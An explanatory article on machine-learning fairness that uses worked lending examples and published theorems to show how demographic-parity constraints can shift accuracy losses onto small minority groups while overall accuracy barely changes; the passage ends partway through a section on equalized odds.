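# How a fairness constraint can lower accuracy for a minority group while overall accuracy barely changes

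## Overall accuracy, group accuracy and parity constraints

A classifier is a program that assigns new cases to categories using patterns in past cases. Lenders use classifiers to decide which applicants get a loan, and employers and hospitals use them to screen candidates and patients. If a classifier approves a much smaller share of one demographic group than of another, its developers can impose a fairness constraint, which requires some rate, such as the fraction of applicants approved, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. The constraint usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Researchers often report the drop as a single number for the whole population, which can be tiny even when a small group receives many more wrong predictions than before.

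The example throughout is an invented lender with 10,000 applicants, 9,500 in a majority group and 500 in a minority group. A group share is the fraction of the population that belongs to a group, and the minority is the group with the smaller share. The minority's share, written p, is 5% here. Every applicant has a recorded label, positive for someone who repays and negative for someone who defaults. The example includes labels for rejected applicants, although a real lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The model predicts the label from data such as income and payment history, and the lender approves everyone with a positive prediction.

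### The basic rates

The base rate is the fraction of a group whose recorded label is positive. It is 60% in the majority, where 5,700 of the 9,500 applicants repay, and 30% in the minority, where 150 of 500 do.

Suppose the lender begins with a model trained for accuracy alone, the baseline model. It approves 5,700 majority applicants, of whom 5,130 repay, and 150 minority applicants, of whom 120 repay. The selection rate, the fraction of a group that the model predicts positive, is then 60% for the majority and 30% for the minority. (The match with the base rates is a convenience of the example; models in general have no such property.)

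The true positive rate is the fraction of people with a positive label whom the model predicts positive. The lender approves 5,130 of the 5,700 good borrowers in the majority (90%) and 120 of the 150 in the minority (80%). The false positive rate is the fraction of people with a negative label whom the model predicts positive. The lender approves 570 of the 3,800 majority defaulters (15%) and 30 of the 350 minority defaulters (8.6%). Precision is the fraction of people predicted positive who have a positive label. Of the people approved, 90% repay in the majority and 80% in the minority. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, warns that many credit models code default as the positive class, which swaps the meaning of false positives and false negatives.

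Group accuracy is the fraction of a group's members whose label the model predicts correctly, counting both the good borrowers it approves and the defaulters it rejects. The baseline model correctly classifies 8,360 majority applicants and 440 minority applicants, which is 88% of each group. Overall accuracy, the same fraction for all 10,000 applicants, is therefore also 88%.

Two formulas tie these quantities together within any group:

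selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

group accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

Accuracy is a crude measure. Because 70% of minority applicants default, a lender that rejected all of them without reading their files would be right in 70% of cases. That figure is a useful baseline for the constrained model's accuracy on this group.

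### Three parity criteria

Demographic parity requires selection rates to be equal across groups. The baseline model violates it by 30 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires only true positive rates to be equal, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as replacements for demographic parity. All three remain in standard use. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, reports each as a gap between groups, where zero means perfect parity.

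The first formula shows why a model can satisfy equalized odds and still violate demographic parity. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) explains that a selection rate mixes the true and false positive rates in proportions set by the base rate, while equalized odds does not involve the base rate. If the minority had the majority's true and false positive rates, 90% and 15%, equalized odds would hold exactly, but the minority's selection rate would be 37.5%, still far below the majority's 60%. A perfect model would also violate demographic parity. It would approve exactly the people who repay, so its selection rates would equal the base rates, 60% and 30%.

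Demographic parity also does not restrict who within a group gets approved. Hardt and his co-authors objected that it allows a lender to accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in another, as long as the percentages match. They noted that this can happen without malice when training data on one group are scarce. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the limiting case, a model that is accurate for the largest group and guesses at random for everyone else. The invented lender could do this by approving each minority applicant with probability 60%. Selection rates would be equal, but minority accuracy would fall from 88% to 46%, and overall accuracy from 88% to 85.9%.

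### Where developers impose the constraint

A parity-constrained model is one that developers train or adjust to make a chosen rate equal, or nearly equal, across groups. They can do this by changing the data, the training objective or the decision threshold.

Pre-processing methods change the training data and then train the model as usual. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods in *Software Fairness Dilemma*. One gives more weight to examples from underrepresented groups. Another rebalances the data across groups and labels and removes labels it identifies as biased. A more thorough approach transforms the features until they carry no information about group membership. Any fixed rule trained on these features automatically satisfies demographic parity, because its predictions cannot contain information about group membership that the features lack.

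In the training objective, the constraint can be hard or soft. Agarwal and his co-authors write the hard version as an optimisation problem. For demographic parity it reads:

minimise overall error, subject to |selection rate of group a − overall selection rate| ≤ c for every group a

The slack c is zero for exact parity, and a small positive c allows a small gap. The soft version drops the condition and minimises overall error plus the size of the violation multiplied by λ, a penalty weight that the developer picks. A small λ leaves a large gap. Agarwal and colleagues connect the two versions with an algorithm that sets the weights. It raises the weight on whichever condition the current model violates, retrains the model with the penalty for misclassifying each example adjusted to match, and repeats until neither step improves the result by more than a chosen tolerance. The final model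 chooses at random among several classifiers. In every version, the error term covers the whole population, so the error rate among the lender's 500 minority applicants has a weight of only 5%.

The third option keeps the trained model and changes the decision threshold. Most classifiers compute a score, such as an estimated probability of repayment, and approve everyone above a threshold. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose a separate threshold for each group. One fixed threshold per group is enough for equal opportunity, but equalized odds generally also needs some randomness, such as approving applicants in a middle band of scores with a set probability. Group-specific thresholds require an attribute-aware model, one that may use group membership when it decides. The method of Agarwal and colleagues needs group membership only during training, so it can produce an attribute-blind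 model, one that may not use group membership when it decides.

The textbook chapter says that training-time constraints are better in principle, because the optimiser can take parity into account from the start, but that threshold adjustment is more practical because it works on any finished model. The evidence on tabular data is more favourable to threshold adjustment than this suggests. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, ran thousands of model evaluations and found that adjusting the most accurate available model after training matched or beat every other method they could feasibly test.

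If the lender uses thresholds, it keeps the majority's cut-off where it was and lowers the minority's until 60% of the minority qualify. It changes the minority's cut-off because doing so for a group of 500 adds fewer total errors than doing so for a group of 9,500. This results in 150 additional approvals, 25 for people who repay and 125 for people who default.

| | Majority, both models | Minority, baseline model | Minority, parity-constrained model |
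|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 80% | 96.7% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 8.6% | 44.3% |
| Precision | 90% | 80% | 48.3% |
| Group accuracy | 88% | 88% | 68% |

Demographic parity now holds exactly, but the model correctly classifies 340 minority applicants, down from 440. Its accuracy for this group is now 68%, which is lower than that of the lender that rejects everyone.

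### The weighted average

The model is now correct for 8,360 + 340 = 8,700 people, so overall accuracy has fallen from 88% to 87%.

The general rule takes two lines to derive. The number of correct predictions is the number in the minority plus the number in the majority. Dividing by the size of the population gives

overall accuracy = p × minority accuracy + (1 − p) × majority accuracy

This is the form in which Zhou, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *FairNet*, define overall accuracy for their own correction method. Write the equation once for the baseline model and once for the parity-constrained model. Both models judge the same people, so p is the same in each, and subtracting one equation from the other leaves

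change in overall accuracy = p × minority change + (1 − p) × majority change

If the minority share p is 5%, a 20-point fall in minority accuracy lowers overall accuracy by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point when majority accuracy is unchanged. Zhao and Gordon (2019) likewise note, in a remark on one of the theorems in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, that overall error can stay small even if the minority group's error is large.

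Someone might still notice a one-point drop in overall accuracy, but the drop disappears if the majority's accuracy rises by 20 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 1.05 points, at the same time. For this lender, that means 100 more correct predictions among the 9,500 people in the majority. The lender gets them by rejecting 50 defaulters it had approved and approving 50 good borrowers it had rejected. The majority's selection rate stays at 60%, so parity still holds, and overall accuracy stays at 88%.

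A gain like that could come from anything else that changed between the two models, such as a better learning algorithm or more careful tuning. Cruz and Hardt identify comparing fairness methods built on different unconstrained base models as one of two common methodological errors in the field. If the parity-constrained model is built on a stronger base than the baseline model, the difference in overall accuracy understates the loss caused by the constraint.

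Turning the identity around gives a bound. Let overall accuracy fall by ε, and suppose first that the majority does not gain. Then

minority loss ≤ ε / p

with equality when the majority does not change at all. A one-point overall fall allows a loss of up to 2 points in a group that makes up half the population, 5 points in a 20% group and 20 points in a 5% group. In a 1% group it allows a loss of 100 points, so it rules out nothing.

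If the majority may gain, the bound loosens. Its accuracy cannot rise by more than its baseline error rate, and the minority cannot lose more accuracy than it had, so in general

minority loss ≤ the smaller of: minority baseline accuracy, and (ε + (1 − p) × majority baseline error) / p

For the invented lender, with a majority error of 12% and no fall in overall accuracy, the second expression comes to 228 points, which is too large to be useful. Arithmetically, overall accuracy could stay unchanged even if the model were wrong about every minority applicant. The overall figure could rule this out only if the majority's baseline error were below about 4.6%. A real constraint is unlikely to have an effect anywhere near this extreme, but that is because of how actual models behave, which the overall figure does not measure.

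Small published drops in overall accuracy can be consistent with large losses for a minority group. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) lists the average accuracy loss from enforcing demographic parity on six datasets, with one figure per dataset, ranging from 0.000 to 0.026. If a minority made up 5% of each dataset and the majority gained nothing, the smallest nonzero figure, 0.007, would allow a minority loss of up to 14 percentage points, and 0.026 would allow up to 52. Because of rounding, even 0.000 could allow a loss of one point. These are upper limits for a hypothetical group share. The minority's actual losses may have been much smaller, or its accuracy may have risen, and we can't tell from a single figure per dataset.

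Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier empirical studies of fairness methods and found that these studies concentrate on overall performance and seldom examine how performance varies between groups.

### Level, gap and loss

Reporting accuracy by group is the obvious remedy, but it can mean reporting any of three measures, which discussions of fairness confuse. The level is a group's accuracy under one model, such as the 68% above. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest level among the groups examined. The gap is the difference in accuracy between two groups under one model. Group accuracy loss is a group's accuracy under the baseline model minus its accuracy under the parity-constrained model, which is 20 points for the lender's minority group.

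A group's accuracy can be low even when a constraint hasn't reduced it. If the group's credit files contain little information, a model might classify 70% of its members correctly with or without the constraint. Accuracy can also remain fairly high after a large loss, as when it falls from 97% to 90%.

The gap causes the most trouble, because fairness metrics are gaps, and a gap can close while the smaller group's accuracy gets worse. The lender's selection-rate gap went from 30 points to zero, and its gap in true positive rates, the measure for equal opportunity, shrank from 10 points to 6.7. Anyone who checked those two metrics and overall accuracy would conclude that the constraint had worked and had lowered overall accuracy by one point. The smaller group's loss of accuracy shows up in the false positive rates, where the gap grew from 6.4 points to 29.3.

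For the same reason, a rise in a group's selection rate or true positive rate is weak evidence about its accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested eight methods on 44 tabular prediction tasks and found that disadvantaged groups frequently gained on both rates while advantaged groups lost. This is evidence about who receives favourable decisions. The lender's minority group also gained on both rates, but its accuracy fell by 20 points.

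A constraint can also close a gap by levelling down, which means reaching parity by making the better-off group, or every group, worse off without helping the worse-off group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. As the constraint tightened towards demographic parity, the advantaged group's selection rate kept falling. When the constraint instead set a minimum selection rate for every group, the disadvantaged group's rate rose until it matched the other group's, and then both rose together. Both constraints brought the gap close to zero, but at very different selection rates.

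A constraint can shrink the accuracy gap between groups while minority accuracy falls and overall accuracy barely changes, if the minority starts with the higher accuracy. Suppose another lender with the same 5% minority has a baseline model that correctly classifies 96% of the minority and 88% of the majority. A constraint lowers minority accuracy to 85% and leaves majority accuracy unchanged. The accuracy gap falls from 8 points to 3 and overall accuracy drops by 0.55 points, while the minority loses 11 points. If the minority starts with the lower accuracy, the gap can shrink during a minority loss only if the majority loses even more, and a loss of that size in 95% of the population would noticeably lower overall accuracy.

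## Why demographic parity costs the smaller group more

Overall accuracy is a weighted average, so a large loss of minority accuracy can go unnoticed, but this doesn't explain why the loss falls on the minority. Raising one group's selection rate satisfies demographic parity just as well as lowering the other's. The loss tends to fall on the minority because the objective counts errors across the whole population, and changing a small group's selection rate usually adds fewer errors to that total.

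The minority's share of the accuracy loss under demographic parity depends on how well the features predict the label and on whether any group makes up more than half of the population.

### Perfectly predictable labels

The argument is simplest when the features determine every label exactly. The baseline model then makes no mistakes, and its selection rate in each group equals the group's base rate. The minority's base rate is a, the majority's is b, and parity requires both groups to have the same selection rate, r.

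If r is higher than a, the lender runs out of good minority borrowers before it reaches the required rate and has to approve defaulters, who make up at least a fraction r − a of the group. If r is lower than a, it has to turn away good borrowers, at least a fraction a − r. Either way the minority's error rate is at least |r − a|, and a lender that makes no unnecessary mistakes achieves exactly that. The same reasoning gives |r − b| for the majority. Weighted by group share, the lowest overall error available at r is

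overall error = p|r − a| + (1 − p)|r − b|

The weighted median of the base rates minimises this sum. It is the base rate of the group that takes the running total of group shares past one half, counting up from the lowest base rate. With two groups of unequal size, that is always the larger group, so the best common rate is its base rate, b.

If r moves one point from b towards a, the minority's error rate falls by one point, which lowers overall error by p points, and the majority's rises by one point, which adds 1 − p. Overall error therefore rises by 1 − 2p, which is positive whenever p is below one half. This is true however far apart the base rates are, so a lender that counts total errors never gains by setting r between them.

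Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 5% of whom belong to a minority group. The base rate of repayment is 10% in the minority and 40% in the majority, so 50 of the 500 minority applicants and 3,800 of the 9,500 majority applicants repay.

| Common selection rate | Minority errors | Majority errors | Minority error rate | Majority error rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 150 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 1.5% |
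| 25% | 75 | 1,425 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 0 | 2,850 | 0% | 30% | 28.5% |

At an approval rate of 40%, the lender approves 150 minority applicants who default and makes no other mistakes. At 25%, accuracy falls by 15 points for each group, but the lender makes ten times as many mistakes in total. Anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick the 40% rate, because its accuracy is 98.5% rather than 85%, even though it misclassifies 30% of minority applicants.

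The minority's loss here equals the gap between the base rates and doesn't depend on p. If the minority shrank from 5% to 1% of applicants, its accuracy would still fall by 30 points, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points instead of 1.5.

The kind of error depends on which group has the higher base rate. If the base rates were swapped, to 40% in the minority and 10% in the majority, the best common approval rate would be 10%. The lender would then reject 150 of the 200 minority applicants who would have repaid. Minority accuracy would again fall by 30 points, but the errors would be wrongly refused loans instead of loans that default.

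If the lender may leave a gap of c between the two selection rates, it keeps the majority's rate at b and moves the minority's only to within c of b. Each point of allowed gap therefore raises the minority's accuracy by one point. A soft penalty with weight λ on the gap instead has a threshold. Closing the gap by one point through the minority's rate reduces the penalty by λ and overall accuracy by p, while doing so through the majority's rate reduces overall accuracy by 1 − p. If λ is smaller than p, the lender does best by leaving the gap alone. Once λ exceeds p, it does best by closing the gap completely, with the minority bearing all of the accuracy loss. Smaller groups therefore lose accuracy under weaker penalties. The threshold is 0.05 for a 5% group and 0.4 for a 40% group.

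### A lower bound on the combined error

A better model can't remove the 30 points. Zhao and Gordon proved that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. Their proof is short. Start with the true labels in one group, where the fraction of positives is the base rate, and replace them one person at a time with the model's predictions, where the fraction of positives is the selection rate. A correct prediction leaves the fraction unchanged, and a wrong one moves it by a single person. The base rate and the selection rate therefore cannot differ by more than the group's error rate:

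|a − r| ≤ minority error rate

|b − r| ≤ majority error rate

Parity makes r the same in both lines. The distance from a to b is at most the distance from a to r plus the distance from r to b, so

minority error rate + majority error rate ≥ |a − b|

At least one group therefore has an error rate of half the gap or more. The proof holds for any algorithm and any features, whether or not the model is allowed to use group membership, and it doesn't require the labels to be predictable.

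The group shares don't appear in the bound either. All three rows of the table above meet the bound exactly, with error rates that add up to 30 points, and so does every other common rate between 10% and 40%. The theorem implies that the groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 points, but not how that error is split between them. Minimising overall error shifts it onto the minority, because overall error weights the minority's error rate by 5% and the majority's by 95%. In Zhao and Gordon's extreme case, the label coincides with group membership. For example, every majority applicant repays and every minority applicant defaults. A lender that approves everyone then satisfies parity and is wrong about the entire minority, but its overall error is only p, the minority's share of applicants.

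With an imperfect baseline, the bound is weaker than it looks because it applies to error, not to the loss of accuracy. The lender in the earlier example, with base rates of 60% and 30%, began with an error rate of 12% in each group. Those rates add up to 24 points, and parity requires a sum of at least 30. The constraint therefore had to add at least 6 points of error across the two groups, but the minority group alone lost 20 points of accuracy.

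### When one group exceeds half the population

The weighted-median argument extends to any number of groups and labels, provided that one group is large enough. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) proved a version that also covers approximate parity in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*. They measure the violation of parity as the absolute difference between each group's rate of receiving a given prediction and the population's rate, summed over all groups and predictions. With two groups and two labels, this sum is twice the gap in selection rates.

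Their Theorem 1 concerns the most accurate classifier whose violation is at most ε. Let the largest group have a share of ½ + δ, where δ is positive. For two labels, the theorem then guarantees for every group that

|selection rate of the group − base rate of the largest group| ≤ (½ + 1/(4δ)) × ε

With more than two labels, the left side becomes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of label frequencies. If parity is exact, ε is zero, and every group's predictions have the same label proportions as the largest group's true labels.

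The proof uses the one-point step from the previous example with some slack added. Suppose the population's overall mix of predictions is a distance d from the largest group's mix of labels. This raises the largest group's error by about d, with a weight of ½ + δ. The other groups' errors can each fall by at most d, and their combined weight is only ½ − δ, so overall error rises by at least 2δd. The tolerance can offset at most ε/2 of that increase, which limits d to ε/(4δ). The remaining ½ε in the formula is how far a single group's mix can be from the overall mix without breaking the constraint.

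How much the theorem guarantees depends heavily on δ. Consider a gap of one percentage point between two groups' selection rates, which corresponds to ε = 0.02. If the majority makes up 95% of the population, both selection rates must lie within about 2.1 points of the majority's base rate. At 55% the margin is 11 points, and at 51% it is 51 points, so the theorem guarantees very little. Exact parity would still force both rates to equal the majority's base rate at 51%, but a small tolerance lets them move much further from it than it would with a larger majority.

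Many training methods don't penalise the gap in selection rates directly. They penalise some other measure of statistical dependence between prediction and group, and Lei and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers three of these:

- mutual information, the amount by which learning someone's prediction reduces uncertainty about their group;
- maximal correlation, the highest correlation obtainable between any numerical coding of the predictions and any numerical coding of the groups;
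- exponential Rényi mutual information, which measures how far the joint frequencies of predictions and groups depart from what independence would produce.

The guarantees for these penalties are weaker in two ways. First, the bounds grow with the square root of ε when ε is small, so the bound for the Rényi measure turns a tolerance of 0.01 into 0.1. Second, they limit only the average distance across groups, weighted by group share, rather than each group's distance. For the Rényi measure with a 95% majority, a tolerance of 0.01 limits the average distance to about 10.6 points, but a 5% group could be 100 points away and add only 5 points to that average. The theorem therefore allows almost any distance for the minority, just as an overall accuracy figure allows almost any error rate for it, because both weight groups by size. Under exact independence, all the penalties again give the same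 result, and every group ends up with the largest group's label frequencies.

Theorem 1 also makes strong assumptions, that the features and group membership together determine the label and that the classifier may use group membership. It describes the best of all possible randomised rules, not what a logistic regression or a neural network will reach on a finite dataset. Lei and colleagues trained such models and saw prediction rates move towards the majority's as the penalty grew. They state that their findings don't apply to equalized odds.

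### Three groups and no majority

The requirement that one group exceed half the population is essential. Without it, "the smaller group pays" is simply false as a general rule.

Suppose three groups make up 45%, 35% and 20% of the applicants, with base rates of 50%, 30% and 10%, and the labels are again perfectly predictable. The weighted median base rate is 30%, because the group with the lowest base rate contains only 20% of the applicants, and adding the group with the next lowest brings the total to 55%.

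| Group share | Base rate | Error rate at a common rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 50% | 20% |
| 35% | 30% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |

Overall error is 13%. The largest group loses as much accuracy as the smallest, and the group in between loses nothing. If the lender used the largest group's base rate of 50% instead, overall error would be 15%, because the two smaller groups together make up 55% of applicants and the largest only 45%.

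The smallest group can even lose no accuracy. If the base rates of the two smaller groups are swapped, so that the 35% group has a base rate of 10% and the 20% group has 30%, the weighted median is still 30%, but it is now the smallest group's base rate. That group's accuracy is unaffected because its base rate is in the middle, while the other two groups lose 20 points each.

Audited populations often contain several ethnic groups or age bands. If one group makes up more than half the population, the ideal solution sets every group's selection rate to that group's base rate. Otherwise, group size alone is not enough to determine which groups lose accuracy.

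### Uncertain labels

Credit files never determine exactly who will repay. Lei and colleagues extend their results to uncertain labels in two further theorems, but the extension covers less than it seems to because it replaces the error rate with a loss that rewards a model for reproducing probabilities. If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, the ideal model under that loss approves them 70% of the time, whereas a model built for accuracy would always approve them.

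Theorem 3 also requires that the features change the odds in a particular way. Whatever an applicant's file contains, it must multiply the base rate of each label by the same factor in every group. With two labels and unequal base rates this is very restrictive. If a file multiplies the chance of repayment by u and the chance of default by v, the two chances must still add up to one in both groups:

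ua + v(1 − a) = 1

ub + v(1 − b) = 1

When a and b differ, the only solution is u = v = 1. Any file that could belong to a member of either group would then have to be useless for predicting repayment. Theorem 4 allows departures from the condition only if they are small relative to ε. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check the assumption on their own datasets because the datasets have too many features.

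If an applicant repays with probability q, approving them is a mistake with probability 1 − q and rejecting them is a mistake with probability q. Switching from rejection to approval therefore adds 1 − 2q expected errors. Without a constraint, the lender minimises errors by approving everyone with q above ½.

Now let the minority have the lower selection rate. The lender can close the gap by approving minority applicants below ½, starting with the most promising, or by rejecting majority applicants just above ½. The further it goes in either direction, the more each changed decision costs. Closing one point of the gap through the minority changes decisions for 1% of a group with share p, and closing it through the majority changes decisions for 1% of a group with share 1 − p. At the optimum, the last bit of the gap must cost the same either way, since otherwise the lender could save errors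 by moving one group a little more and the other a little less. This gives

p × (1 − 2 × minority threshold) = (1 − p) × (2 × majority threshold − 1)

Call half of each side λ. Solving for the thresholds,

minority threshold = ½ − λ/p

majority threshold = ½ + λ/(1 − p)

where λ takes whatever value makes the selection rates equal. If the minority starts with the higher selection rate, the plus and minus signs trade places. For a 10% minority, the threshold moves nine times as far as the majority's.

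Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, showed that the most accurate classifier under a constraint of this kind compares each person's probability of a positive label with an adjusted threshold. Their 2017 preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification*, covers the case where the model may use group membership and the adjustment is one constant per group. Those constants are inversely proportional to group share when the cost parameter of their fairness measure equals the sensitive group's share, the setting that corresponds to the difference in selection rates. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the same form from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on the most powerful statistical tests. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class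 classification* (2021) derives it as the two-label case of a more general rule.

### A worked example with uncertain labels

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of 10,000 applicants. In the majority, the probability of repaying is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the minority, 30% of applicants have no chance of repaying, and the other 70% have probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.7. The baseline threshold of 0.5 selects 50% of the majority and 20% of the minority.

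Changing a group's threshold by x changes its selection rate by x in the opposite direction. To close the gap, the two thresholds must move by a total of 0.3, with the minority's moving nine times as far as the majority's. The minority's threshold therefore falls by 0.27, from 0.50 to 0.23, and the majority's rises by 0.03, from 0.50 to 0.53. Both groups now have a selection rate of 47%.

| | Minority | Majority | Overall |
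|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline selection rate | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| Constrained selection rate | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Baseline accuracy | 79.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |
| Constrained accuracy | 72.2% | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Accuracy loss in points | 7.3 | 0.09 | 0.8 |

The constraint changes the decision for 270 people in each group. In the minority, it approves applicants with repayment probabilities between 23% and 50%. About 99 of them repay and 171 default, which adds about 73 errors. In the majority, it rejects applicants with probabilities between 50% and 53%, which adds only about 8 errors. The minority's increase is larger because its applicants are much further from 50%, the point where approval and rejection are equally likely to be correct. The minority's accuracy falls below the 75.5% that the lender would achieve by rejecting the whole group.

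The lender could also reach parity by leaving the majority's threshold at 0.5, but the minority would then lose 9 points of accuracy and overall accuracy would fall by 0.9 points. Raising the majority's threshold slightly reduces the overall loss, because rejecting the majority's borderline applicants barely lowers accuracy. This would not help if labels were perfectly predictable. If the lender instead moved both thresholds by 0.15, each group's accuracy, and therefore overall accuracy, would fall by 2.25 points, nearly three times the overall loss at the optimum.

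The same calculation works for any minority share p. With these two distributions, the minority loses 0.09(1 − p)², the majority 0.09p², and the population 0.09p(1 − p).

| Group share p | Loss in that group | Loss in the other group | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.25 points | 2.25 points | 2.25 points |
| 20% | 5.76 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 10% | 7.29 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 8.12 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
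| 1% | 8.82 | less than 0.01 | 0.09 |

As the group shrinks, its accuracy loss rises towards 9 points and the overall accuracy loss falls towards zero. Anyone who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the constraint was doing less harm to accuracy.

The losses are more unequal than the shifts because a larger shift changes more decisions, and the additional ones concern people whose labels are easier to predict. If applicants are spread evenly around the threshold, the loss grows with the square of the shift, so a ninefold difference in shifts becomes an 81-fold difference in losses. The loss also grows faster as the constraint tightens. If the lender in the example closed only half of the gap, from 30 points to 15, accuracy for the minority would fall by 1.8 points, and closing the other half would lower it by another 5.5. Zeng and colleagues proved the corresponding result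 for overall error, which rises with each reduction in the permitted gap by at least as much as it did with the previous reduction of the same size.

### What the threshold formula does not guarantee

The formula fixes the ratio of the threshold shifts, but the losses also depend on how many people lie in the ranges that the thresholds cross, so the majority can sometimes lose more accuracy than the minority. Suppose that the minority is again 10% and has a selection rate of 20%, but none of its members have a repayment probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The majority has a selection rate of 50%, and 30% of its members have repayment probabilities spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.51. The best way to reach parity is to reject those borderline majority applicants. The majority's threshold rises to 0.51, and the minority's falls to 0.41, which changes no decisions for the minority. The majority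 loses 0.3 points of accuracy and the minority loses nothing.

Changing a group's selection rate lowers overall accuracy less when the group is smaller, but changing the majority's rate can lower it even less if the majority has many borderline cases. Rejecting people who are about equally likely to have a positive or negative label barely lowers accuracy, so having many such cases in the majority limits the loss for both groups. The minority's loss becomes large when the majority has too few of these cases to close the gap.

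Zeng and colleagues found that, with more than two groups, each group's threshold moves by its own constant divided by its share of the population, and that the constants add up to zero. For the same constant, a smaller group's threshold still moves further. But a group with a middling selection rate may have a constant near zero, so the smallest of three groups can avoid the accuracy loss under uncertain labels too.

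The direction of the shift depends on a group's baseline selection rate, not its size. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, proved that when an optimal classifier may use group membership, enforcing parity never raises the threshold for the group with the lower baseline selection rate and never lowers it for the other. The first group's selection rate can therefore only rise or stay the same, and its precision can only fall or stay the same. In lending, a minority with a lower selection rate gets more loans, and a smaller fraction of its borrowers repay. Yang and colleagues found that neither pattern has to hold for attribute-blind models, which don't use group membership.

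These results compare one ideal model with another. The threshold of ½ is already the most accurate for each group, so the constraint can't raise accuracy in either. A real baseline model may estimate probabilities badly, in which case shifting the threshold can happen to correct some of its mistakes. The formula also assumes that probabilities vary continuously. If many applicants share the same score, the lender may have to approve a random fraction of them to make the selection rates match.

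### Numerical scores

Some models predict a number, such as a salary or a student's grade, instead of a category. Demographic parity then requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in both groups. Accuracy is usually measured by squared error, which penalises one large miss more than several small ones with the same total.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found the most accurate predictor that satisfies this requirement. It starts from the best unconstrained prediction and matches people by rank. Someone at the 70th percentile of predicted salaries in the minority, for example, corresponds to someone at the 70th percentile in the majority. Both then receive the same weighted average:

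common prediction = p × minority prediction + (1 − p) × majority prediction

The resulting distribution is the Wasserstein barycenter of the two original ones, a kind of average that minimises the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to them. The squared distance, W², is the average squared difference between the predictions of people with the same rank. The theorem assumes that the model may use group membership and that the unconstrained predictions in each group have a continuous distribution.

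The formula places the common prediction close to the majority's. A minority member's prediction moves a fraction 1 − p of the distance to their counterpart's, and a majority member's moves only a fraction p. Squaring these distances and averaging over each group gives the error that parity adds:

added minority error = (1 − p)²W²

added majority error = p²W²

The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by group share:

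added overall error = p(1 − p)²W² + (1 − p)p²W² = p(1 − p)W²

These are the multipliers from the lending example, with W² in place of 0.09.

Suppose predicted salaries are $10,000 higher for the majority than for the minority at every rank, and the minority makes up 5% of the population. Demographic parity then raises the minority's predictions by $9,500 and lowers the majority's by $500. In squared thousands of dollars, the added error is 90.25 for the minority, 0.25 for the majority and 4.75 overall. The minority's added error is 19 times the overall figure and 361 times the majority's.

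The majority loses a little accuracy here, whereas it lost none when labels were perfectly predictable. The difference comes from how error is measured. When a lender counts wrong decisions, each point of movement adds as much error for a group as the one before, so the best common value is a weighted median, which coincides with the larger group's value. Under squared error, the first few dollars of movement add almost no error and later ones add much more, so the best common value is a weighted mean. If the minority is 5% of the population, that mean lies only 5% of the way from the majority's value to the minority's.

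Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, extends the lower bound on combined error to numerical predictions by models that cannot use group membership. When parity holds, the two groups' root-mean-square errors must add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their distributions of true values. Zhao also repeats the warning that overall error can barely change while the minority's error rises.

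The predictor of Chzhen and colleagues reaches that minimum sum when the features and group membership determine the true values exactly. Its root-mean-square errors are then (1 − p)W for the smaller group and pW for the larger, which add up to W. In the salary example, they are $9,500 and $500. If each group's error were $5,000, the sum would still be $10,000, but the overall squared error would rise from 4.75 million to 25 million squared dollars.

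## When the loss falls elsewhere: other parity criteria and models that cannot see group membership

With one large group and one small group, demographic parity usually causes most of the accuracy loss in the minority and leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. Equalized odds often lowers accuracy for the majority instead, and therefore overall accuracy, when the model predicts the majority better than the minority.

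### Equalized odds and ROC curves

A score yields a different classifier at each threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all of them, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical. A strict threshold gives a point near the bottom left, where the lender approves almost nobody, and a loose one gives a point near the top right, where it approves almost everybody. Random guessing gives the diagonal between those corners. A perfect model reaches the top left corner, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

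Each group has its own curve. By choosing at random between thresholds, the lender can also reach points on straight lines between parts of the curve, and any point between those lines and the diagonal. Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, so the lender can only use points it can reach for every group, as Hardt and colleagues showed. At each false positive rate, the group with the lowest curve limits the true positive rate for all groups.

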